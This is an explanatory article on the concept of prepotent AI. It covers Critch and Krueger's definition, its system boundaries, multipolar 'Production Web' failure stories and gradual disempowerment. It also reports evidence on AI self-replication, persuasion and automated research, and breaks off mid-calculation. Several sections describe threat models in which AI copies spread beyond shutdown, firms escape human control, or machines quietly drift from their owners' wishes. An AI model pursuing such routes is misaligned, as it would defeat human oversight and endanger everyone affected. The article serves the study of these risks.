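# Prepotent AI: how to judge whether an AI system would be unstoppable and its effects irreversible

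## What "prepotent AI" means and why the term was coined

Prepotent AI is artificial intelligence whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has changed it, in a way that humanity could neither stop nor reverse. The term addresses the much older question of when people would lose control of the future to a technology they made. Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and David Krueger, of the Mila institute in Montreal, introduced it in June 2020 in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. ARCHES describes twenty-nine directions of technical research that might make human extinction through AI less likely.

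In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview the same year, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said he had deliberately left out any argument that such an extinction is coming, because he did not want to divide readers who put the risk at 1% from readers who put it at 30%. He and Krueger needed a way to identify the dangerous kind of AI, and it had to keep working even if the methods of building AI changed.

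### The wording of the definition

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if its deployment would "transform the state of humanity's habitat" in a manner "at least as impactful as humanity and unstoppable to humanity". "At least as impactful as humanity" means that its effects on the world would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. "Unstoppable to humanity" means that "no concurrently existing collective of humans" would be able to stop or reverse those effects, even if all its members suddenly agreed to try. Altering the form the change takes does not count as stopping it.

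The word "would" in the definition means that a system is prepotent because of what would follow if somebody deployed it, much as a sealed bottle of cyanide is already lethal. A finished model on a disconnected server can therefore be prepotent before it has had any effect on the Earth. A forum digest, *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, mistakenly has "development" where the original has "deployment". On that wording, building the system would itself have to transform the planet, and the definition would no longer cover the period in which people have a prepotent system and can still decide not to use it.

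A technology can also become prepotent after it is already in use, for example through wider adoption or new abilities. Critch and Krueger call this a "prepotent AI deployment event", just as they do the release of a technology that is already prepotent, because the loss of control that follows may be much the same.

The definition also says "relative to humanity" in parentheses, so whether a technology is prepotent depends partly on the people who face it. Since the clause about stopping refers to the humans alive at the time, the same model could be prepotent in a world that has no means of finding and shutting down its copies, but not in one that has. Judging whether a model is prepotent therefore requires knowing the state of human defences at the time, as well as examining the model.

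Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he chose "prepotent" because it was an uncommon but real word. In English it means very powerful, or superior in force, influence or authority. Its cognates in French and other Latin-descended languages mean arrogant or despotic, which Critch and his co-author note is more specific than they intend. The definition doesn't require the change to be bad. Critch's example of a benign prepotent technology is one that builds infrastructure across the world to look after everyone's health and education, and that nobody can switch off. He thought some people would object to it just because it couldn't be switched off, and he called it dangerous to aim for.

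Critch and Krueger answer "probably yes" to whether anyone could build prepotent AI, because there is no reason evolution would have made humans the best possible controllers of their physical surroundings. They argue here only that such a system is physically possible, without giving a date or a probability.

### Transformative, prepotent, unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as a type of transformative AI, a term that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, introduced in 2016 for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They treat unsurvivable AI, whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species could not live, as a type of prepotent AI. Their diagram shows the three categories as nested regions.

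In the interview, Critch illustrated the outer gap with a robot that sells solar panels from door to door. It sells them so cheaply that every roof gets one, fossil fuels become unnecessary, states depend less on each other for energy, and geopolitics changes. That might well be transformative, but the robot is not prepotent, because people could end its campaign by all agreeing not to answer the door. He offered electricity as a harder comparison. He thought that if all humans decided today to give it up, the transition would be very difficult, but they could probably manage it. He concluded that dependence is one of the main ways a technology could become unstoppable, because people build it into everything they do until they can no longer remove it.

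Without the narrower category of prepotent AI, "transformative AI" covers very different outcomes. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith observes that a level of AI progress that disempowered all humans would count as transformative AI. Critch's solar panels might count too. Someone who forecasts "transformative AI by 2035" therefore hasn't said whether to expect a cheap source of energy or the end of human control.

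The boundary is less clear in the wider literature than in the diagram. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects six definitions of transformative AI, two of which mention change that is irreversible in practice or hard to reverse. Those two definitions make part of the unstoppability clause a feature of transformative AI in general. The requirement that remains unique to prepotence is that even a united humanity could not stop or reverse the change.

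Because the categories nest, the corresponding moments have a fixed order in time. Write T_trans for the moment when a transformative technology is in use, T_prep for the moment when a prepotent one is, and T_MPAI for the moment when an unsurvivable one is. Then

T_trans ≤ T_prep ≤ T_MPAI.

After T_trans, a vast change to the Earth will happen, but people may still be able to stop or reverse it. After T_prep, they cannot, though they may keep some ability to steer it. After T_MPAI, they cannot prevent human extinction. These moments may be far apart or coincide. If there is an interval between T_trans and T_prep, people could see the change under way during that time and still stop it. There would be no such interval if a technology were prepotent on the day of its release.

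MPAI stands for "misaligned prepotent AI", a label Critch came to regret. AI alignment is the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of someone else, who may be a person, an institution or all of humanity. The report counts a prepotent system as misaligned if humanity would not survive it, so "misaligned prepotent" and "unsurvivable" describe the same systems. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he would rather have written "unsurvivable" throughout, but some readers of the draft preferred the familiar word "misaligned". He disliked the value judgement hidden in that word. Oddly, a prepotent AI that kept humanity alive in permanent misery would not be misaligned under this definition. The report also notes a small set of cases between the inner categories, in which AI leads to a human extinction that people could have prevented at every step but never did.

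### Why they did not start from superintelligence

Two better-known terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, were already available in 2020. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. The Institute for Law & AI lists about twenty versions of that idea, and Carlsmith remarks that people sometimes use the term to mean little more than "the big AI thing". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Both terms describe what a machine can do, whereas prepotence describes what would happen to the Earth and to people's control over it, and any set of abilities with that result would qualify.

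Critch and Krueger grant that superintelligence simplifies some arguments, since it seems physically possible and plausibly sufficient for disaster, but they object that it is not necessary. A machine could lack most of the competencies in Bostrom's definition and still put humanity's survival at risk if it were strong enough in a few that mattered, such as copying itself very fast or manipulating governments. They call such sets of abilities "minimum viable existential risks". People who wait for a machine that excels in practically every field may therefore wait until after the danger has arrived. In the interview, Critch said his practical motive was to keep people from putting off the problem until superintelligence existed.

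Critch and Krueger also wanted a concept that did not depend on the machine being something close to a rational agent, with goals that it pursues consistently. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, or prepotent, but his arguments assume an agent of this kind. One of them, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. But a crowd of trading programs or a fast-copying piece of software may have no single goal, and people might still be unable to stop it.

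Bostrom's assumption of agency gives a general reason to expect resistance, because a goal-directed machine would have a motive to keep itself running. Without that assumption, anyone who claims that a particular technology would be prepotent has to explain exactly what would defeat the people trying to stop it, and has to do so separately for each technology.

An early commentary, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), suggests that prepotence may be a more useful concept than superintelligence for analysing existential risk, and asks whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent makes sense. Taken literally, the two definitions allow for one. A machine that surpassed every human mind but only answered questions in a building whose staff could cut the power would be superintelligent, yet deploying it in that form need not transform or take over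 anything. How long it would stay like that is an empirical question.

### Turing and Wiener

The report quotes two forerunners from the first years of computing, whose worries differed slightly. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the mathematician Alan Turing supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought that once they had started, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing's argument, like Bostrom's, depends on the machines' superior intellect.

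In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener then considered machines with whose operation "we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started", because they act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to gather the data in time. He concluded that people who use such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

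The bottle factory does harm without being intelligent, because its owner, who could have shut it down on any day of those six months, finds out too late. Wiener's fast and irrevocable agency is the closer precursor of the unstoppability clause, since it requires only a process too fast for humans to intervene in, not an intellect above the human level. Neither man's warning included a measure of size. Critch and Krueger added the comparison with everything humanity has done to the Earth.

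### What became of the term

Few writers seem to have adopted the word. People discussed it in the months after the report, mostly on blogs and forums where extinction risk was already a topic, and it has since appeared in reference works. The literature review by the Institute for Law & AI lists it under "critical hazardous capabilities", next to rogue AI, runaway AI and APS systems (systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness). The entry reproduces the one-sentence definition but omits the explanations of its two halves, including that "unstoppable" means unstoppable even by people in complete agreement.

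The review's classification of prepotence is slightly awkward, because the term is defined by an impact and a failure to stop it, not by a capability. According to the review, people may be able to apply definitions based on societal impact only in retrospect, once the technology has spread through the economy. That is a serious problem for a term whose only use is to warn people beforehand.

Policy writing mostly uses other terms. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people who write about AI governance, mainly discusses six: frontier AI, advanced AI, general-purpose AI, AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence. The idea behind prepotence has spread more widely than the term. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that activating a superintelligent AI before anyone has solved the alignment problem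 would be irreversible, because people could never regain control over it or change its goals. That is close to the unstoppability clause, but it is tied to superintelligence, which Critch and Krueger had tried to separate from prepotence.

Critch developed the part of the report that least resembles the usual scenario of a single out-of-control AI. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out as a result of AI technology, although no single person or machine is the cause. Krueger is now the founding CEO of Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI, according to the biographical note on his *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026).

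### Three cases to test

Three invented cases, each awkward for the definition in a different place, help to show how much it covers.

- In the spreading fleet, copies of one AI model multiply across the world's computers.
- In the machine economy, competing automated firms trade with one another and can together run and grow without people.
- In the obedient state system, a very powerful AI does whatever one government tells it to do, including stopping.

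To decide whether any of them is prepotent, and what would follow if it were, one has to ask in order:

1. Which machines count as the system?
2. Which capabilities would give it such power, and does it need general intelligence to have them?
3. Would its effects match those of humanity so far?
4. What does it mean to say that humanity could not stop it?
5. What could the available means of stopping it achieve?
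6. Could people undo the change, and up to what date?
7. Could anyone recognise all this before deployment?
8. Would humans survive?

The answers also bear on whether prepotence is the right threshold to watch. Alternatives include the arrival of AGI or transformative AI, and a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

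## Deciding which machines count as one system

Anyone judging whether an AI system is prepotent first has to know which machines belong to it. Critch and Krueger define an AI system as "any collection of one or more automated decision-making units". The units may cooperate or compete, and so may the people who made them. A chess program fits this definition, as do ten thousand copies of one model or all the trading software on a stock exchange.

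The definition leaves out the word "agent" so that it covers simple tools and whole "societies of machines" as well as agents. For a similar reason, the paper describes people as delegating tasks to machines, which avoids treating a program as having a point of view and keeps attention on the people responsible for it. But leaving out agency makes it harder to decide which machines count as one system. An agent's goal helps an observer tell which parts belong to it, because they work towards the same end. Without a goal to go by, an observer can group almost any machines into a single system, or split them up again.

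Whether machines are counted separately or as one system can change whether they are judged prepotent. Suppose a court could close any one of a thousand automated mining companies within a week, but the other 999 would take over its mines. Someone who examines the companies one at a time will find that none is prepotent, even though the thousand together may be.

### Copies, rivals and borrowed parts

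The smallest candidate is a single running model, but a powerful model is unlikely to remain the only one. Critch and Krueger propose, as their "multiplicity thesis", that soon after someone learns to delegate work effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will have incentives to seek a share in controlling it, and its makers or their rivals will have incentives to replicate it. The makers can sell copies, and competing research groups that have seen what is possible can build their own versions. A developer who tests one model before release is therefore testing only one of the systems likely to exist later.

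A population of AI systems can behave in ways that nobody would predict from one member. Critch and Krueger's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms. They also consider the opposite case, in which separate AI systems coordinate unexpectedly well and can bargain collectively with states or large corporations.

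For engineering purposes, Critch and Krueger count systems by how their parts communicate. Units are "operationally separated" if each has fast connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators but only slow ones to other units. By that count, a fleet of copies on different continents is many systems. They warn that treating the fleet as one agent would hide problems such as how to divide responsibilities among the units, but they accept that both views can be useful. Judging whether people could stop the fleet requires treating it as one system, because a single surviving copy may be enough to restart the fleet.

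Critch and Krueger suggest an existing formalism for groups that serve a common purpose, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Each unit chooses its actions based on its own limited observations, and all the units share one reward. They think that theorems about whether a group of AI systems is likely to become prepotent will need such precise models. The shared reward suits copies that work for one owner much better than it suits competing firms, which each have their own reward.

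A product can also become prepotent by using a part that someone else made. In an example from Critch and Krueger, Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online platform for machine-learning development. The system lacks some key cognitive ability, so it is not prepotent. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent.

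Group A could have tested its system before release and correctly found that it was not prepotent by itself. Group B published an algorithm that was harmless until something ran it. Some members of each group might even have foreseen the result and carried on because their own incentives favoured it. Critch and Krueger compare them to countries that keep emitting carbon, and write that the world could accumulate "AI pollution" in this way. They conclude that somebody has to assess what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination.

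The system to judge here is Group A's running software together with whatever it has absorbed. Group B shares the responsibility, but its other products are not part of the system. It is harder to decide what counts as one system when one machine builds another. In a footnote, Critch and Krueger ask whether System A has "brought about" unsurvivable conditions if it builds System B and System B produces them. They leave the question open, but note that any scientific claim that a system will not bring about such conditions requires an answer to it.

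### Firms that no longer need people

The largest unit Critch and Krueger consider is a whole economy. In their scenario, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Later, autonomous corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, where they can supply the others with raw materials. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans, people would have nothing left to offer or withhold in trade. Critch and Krueger think this "could constitute prepotence for the collective machine economy", even though no one had decided to build or deploy that economy.

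They credit the argument to Turing's 1951 lecture, though the passage they quote from it doesn't discuss trade. The argument also has a gap, because people who have lost their bargaining power as workers and customers may still be able to use laws and armies to stop the machines.

The following year, Critch told the story in more detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, which contains four versions of what he calls the Production Web. In the first, technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions, and soon the software can do most of the managers' work. Companies that do not automate fall behind. The mostly automated ones begin trading with each other in materials, property, construction and utilities, until together they can operate with no input from outside. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their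 transactions. Meanwhile, people receive so many cheap goods that it is nearly impossible to argue in court that the companies do harm. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs, and machines defend those facilities too well for anyone to shut them down.

Humans lose control in every version. The second begins with automating engineers instead of managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose influence. The fourth takes about two years and begins with software that negotiates deals in a new digital currency.

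In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that the outcome of some processes depends little on who takes which step. He calls such a process a robust agent-agnostic process, and his example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Anyone can walk in front, and if one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one person to leave it. In the Production Web, competition to produce keeps the process on course, as the shared destination does for the friends, because companies that don't slow down replace any that do. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, added under the name tkgilbert that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the actions of particular firms do.

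The candidate for the prepotent system is the collection of firms, not the competition among them, because competition is not itself an automated decision-making unit. Competition explains why the collection would outlast any of its members. Critch chose not to call this process an agent, because he thought that would cause more confusion than it was worth. For readers who insist on the term, he offered an informal test: the process should extend across several smaller agents and tend to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them.

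### How people drop out

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, gives a fuller account of how an economy might reach that point. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. For example, a consumer can buy coffee because many people earn a living growing, shipping and making it, and the consumer has money mainly because somebody pays for his or her work too.

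If AI takes over the work, wages stop being households' main source of income. Households then buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and production shifts to meet other demand. Competition pushes firms to hand work to AI, because a firm that keeps close human oversight decides more slowly than its rivals. A firm can also copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Once people expect machines to take over a job, fewer of them learn it, which makes the replacement more likely.

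Damage in one institution can spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits to influence laws and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no machine seeks power, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

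The figures in the paper do not show that this has begun. Consumer spending has been fairly stable at about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. Their forecast depends on that difference. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies another assumption behind them, that technical progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power.

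Their account also fits awkwardly with the definition of an AI system. An economy, a culture or a state contains people and needs them for most of the process. Only the automated part can be an AI system, and at first it cannot run alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single agent causing a defining event. If so, the "prepotent AI deployment event" in an economy would be the day the automated part could first run without people, and people might not notice it.

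### Would honest machines have warned their owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the Production Web in the discussion that followed Critch's post. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI served the shareholders. An AI chief executive that worked for its board would explain to the directors where all the firms were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as it had into building factories. Christiano thought that the machines in the stories were failing their own users, and that the stories would be mostly implausible if developers could align each system with the person it worked for.

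Carl Shulman, another researcher, extended this to governments. Honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated competition was about to kill them. Those governments are few enough to reach an agreement, and they can force companies to slow down.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that a number very close to 1 can behave quite differently from 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. That analogy works only if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, which Christiano doubted. Critch also gave a more concrete example, in which an automated chief executive at first checks in with its board regularly, but the meetings slow the company down. The board tells it to go ahead without them, even after the chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer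 that all boards kept the meetings, but they never agree to do so.

In Critch's view, each machine in this story has followed its instructions, and the failure lies in the bargaining between the companies. Christiano replied that a machine which keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment. Another participant suggested that they really disagreed about how much work a check-in would take. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the machine was only slightly misaligned and competition caused most of the harm. If it took a large part of the effort that went into training the machine, alignment was the unsolved problem.

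They also differed on how quickly competition would punish owners who spent money on people. Christiano gave a calculation. Suppose that the average owner reinvests 99% of income and a humane owner reinvests 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, the humane owner's share of it has fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the fall is smaller still:

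new share ÷ old share = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The humane owner's share falls by about a third during an enormous expansion, but the owner ends up vastly richer. Critch agreed that keeping humans alive would cost little in the long run, but he feared that small early advantages would add up, because the easiest way for a humane company or country to keep its influence would be to copy the ruthless ones or invest in them. Christiano asked for a concrete case in which, say, American and Chinese manufacturers cooperate against the interests of both countries. He argued that a firm would lose money by giving its know-how to foreign rivals. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but this example wasn't convincing, and he left the wider confusion for a later post.

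In 2021, Critch personally estimated the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance that a single power would take over the world at about 3%. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which many machines also produce the disaster together. But he held that each machine is individually misaligned, because it looks for plans whose results people will approve of in hindsight.

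Christiano's argument is a good reason to inspect individual machines, since honest ones would raise the alarm and help their owners stop. The collection should also be examined, because in the Production Web, closing one company would not end the process, whether the fault lay in the machines or in the market.

### Where to draw the line

If any collection of automated units can count as one system, a critic can group all of them into a single system. The world economy already changes the Earth on a vast scale, and it is hard to see who could halt it. If it counted as prepotent AI, the term would already apply today and be useless as a warning.

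Part of the answer is that the units have to be automated, and farmers, lorry drivers and shoppers are not. Without them, the software left in today's economy could not keep a mine or a port open for long. Labour's 60% share of American GDP also suggests this, though it measures who receives the money rather than how much would still work if the workers left. So today's economy as a whole is not an AI system, and its automated part could not continue the transformation alone. But this answer becomes weaker as machines take over more jobs, and it doesn't settle which machines count as one system.

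Critch and Krueger do not supply a rule for that. One can build a usable one from Critch's observation that a robust process keeps going when someone interferes with one participant:

1. Name the change to the Earth that is in question, and start with the unit that somebody has deployed or is about to deploy.
2. Suppose that people switched off this unit and nothing else. Add every automated unit that would continue or restart the change without a new human decision, including copies and any successors the unit had built.
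3. Repeat this with the larger set until switching off the whole set would end the machines' part in the change.
4. Leave out people, and leave out machines that people could use to resist.

Under this rule, the thousand mining companies count as one system because each would take over another's mines. The last step matters because prepotence is relative to humanity, including the tools humanity has. A program that finds and deletes runaway copies belongs on the human side as long as it does what its operators want. An analyst who put all AI into a single system would fail to count that program among humanity's defenses.

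The rule gives the wrong answer where a human decision is only a formality. Critch's post also includes a story called Flash War, in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. The rule counts the two countries' systems as one in the automatic version, because one country's system would keep fighting if the other's were switched off. In the other version it counts them as separate because an officer has to act, even though that officer may have no real freedom to refuse. The rule fails in the same way when a board of directors approves every step towards automation because refusing would bankrupt the company.

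It seems better to keep the simple rule, even though that means recognising some dangerous collections too late. The rule could be changed to ignore any decision that competition or orders had effectively forced, but people make such decisions in every competitive market, so the changed rule would start to include much of today's economy again.

The rule also depends on a forecast. Before Group A's release, listing the company's software would not have revealed the boundary, because the missing part was about to appear in public. And the rule ignores people who would restart a system on purpose. If thousands of them hold a copy of the model, switching off every running copy ends the machines' part in the change, but perhaps only until someone restarts one the next morning.

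### The boundary in the three cases

The spreading fleet counts as one system, even though its copies run on separate computers and seldom communicate. It includes every copy that would keep multiplying if the others disappeared, along with any successors those copies build. Copies of the same model that a company or government still controls, and could use to hunt down the rest, are not part of the system.

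The machine economy counts as one system once its firms can replace each other and run without people, even if they have different owners and goals and compete with each other. Before that point, it is a mixture of people and machines, and calling it an AI system would stretch the definition. This rule excludes firms where people still make the decisions, even if competition leaves those people little choice, so it is probably too narrow.

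The obedient state system consists of the AI and the automated units that carry out its orders (drones, surveillance software and factories). The government is not part of the system because it consists of people, though foreigners may experience the two as a single power. The officials who can tell the system to stop therefore count as part of humanity when judging whether humanity could stop it.

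## Which capabilities could make a system prepotent without general intelligence

Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might make a system prepotent without general intelligence: copying itself very fast, manipulating nations, and outperforming the world's scientists and engineers. Holden Karnofsky adds a fourth possibility, that machines no smarter than people could win by outnumbering them. Researchers have begun to measure early forms of the first three, but on a scale far below the one in the definition of prepotence.

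### Copying faster than people can respond

Critch and Krueger argue that a replicator need not be clever, comparing it to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus breaks down the animal's cells for material to make more viruses, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, and they call this "a domain-specific problem". Similarly, AI systems would be prepotent if they copied themselves and used up the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene.

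Whether a population of copies grows depends on two rates. Suppose that each copy makes b new copies a day on average, and that people remove a fraction d of the existing copies each day. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is roughly

N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t).

With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the population doubles about every week. If the two values are swapped, it halves about every week. Neither rate measures intelligence, so the comparison with a virus still holds here. But defenders learn, and each weakness they repair lowers b, while better detection raises d.

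The UK government's AI Security Institute uses 20 evaluations, called RepliBench, to track the skills a self-copying model would need. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. The tasks are simplified, and in December 2025 the Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

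RepliBench tests the steps of self-replication separately. The AI Security Institute explains that a model that cannot do every step probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. For example, if a model completed each of four independent stages 60% of the time, it would complete the whole sequence in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). The scores also don't measure whether a model would try to copy itself without being asked.

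Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of the whole self-replication sequence on 12 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, small models could perform the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. Larger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security measures. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that nobody could shut down such a population from one central point. It also expected the copies to spread slowly, mainly across poorly secured machines.

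A slow replicator lacks the advantage that makes the virus deadly. Copies that occupy computers also do not consume the Earth's physical resources. Anthropic's results are therefore relevant to whether copies could survive, but hardly relevant to whether they could transform the planet. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but cautioned against treating it as a prediction.

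Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, describes the threat of self-replicating AI as less novel than it seems, and self-spreading malware is decades old. But according to Anthropic, an AI replicator, unlike earlier malware, could work out by itself how to deal with unfamiliar devices. If so, it could find new ways to spread after defenders had blocked the old ones.

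### Persuading nations to give up control

The second ability, which Critch and Krueger call social acumen, would let a system manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. As evidence that words can have such power, they cite the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's highly influential language at a time of geopolitical unrest. The example shows that persuasion can help start a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence that persuasion can make a catastrophe unstoppable, because Hitler also commanded a party, a police force and an army, and other nations still defeated him.

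Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had proven skill in persuasion. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat, and outperformed every group of human persuaders.

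| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies for the contest, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI and study what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it produced 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54.

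The restriction cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver and not to require unusual insight into people. This supports the idea that one narrow strength can be enough to beat experts. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

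One conversation with a stranger therefore has little lasting effect, though nobody has tested whether the effects of hundreds of conversations would add up. The participants were also paid volunteers with at most a pound at stake. A government considering handing over its power stations would hear from ministers, courts, generals and rival advisers, some of whom would have persuasive AI of their own. The experiments show that AI can win an argument with an individual, but getting a nation to surrender its resources would be much harder.

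### Outdoing the world's scientists and engineers

Critch and Krueger call a system "technologically autonomous" if it could outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new, independent research. Such a system might build other AI that is prepotent, if whatever sets its priorities directed it to. It might also expand its activities in the physical world until people could no longer contend with it, as other animals cannot contend with human industry.

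The closest measurements come from AI research, where a capable system might help design its own successors. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its software. On narrow tasks such as making a training program run faster, Claude achieved a 3-fold speed-up in mid-2025 and later a 52-fold speed-up. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure the part of research that is easiest to count. People may still have chosen the problems and judged the answers.

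In late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made an outside assessment with extensive access to Anthropic's staff and data. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an employee of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, reports the main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

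On the simplest reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). That would be a large effect, but people still work in the laboratory. Hyperdimensional also cites sceptics who objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

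The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from 30 November 2026, describes companies where AI agents write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Institute is uncertain how far this automation will go, and sees reasons why progress could slow down or speed up.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, is much more doubtful. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he calls the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense", because the machine would also have to improve its hardware and test its successors exhaustively in the real world. The same article describes an experiment in which an AI system made only modest gains over four rounds of improving a language model. Bentley's objection does not contradict METR's finding, since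 METR measured how much AI helps a company that already has staff and data centres. But it counts against technological autonomy, which requires a machine to outdo industry as well as science.

### Outnumbering people

Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes machines with roughly human abilities. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks they would be dangerous even if none was a genius.

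His estimate of the size of that population starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run a single copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years,

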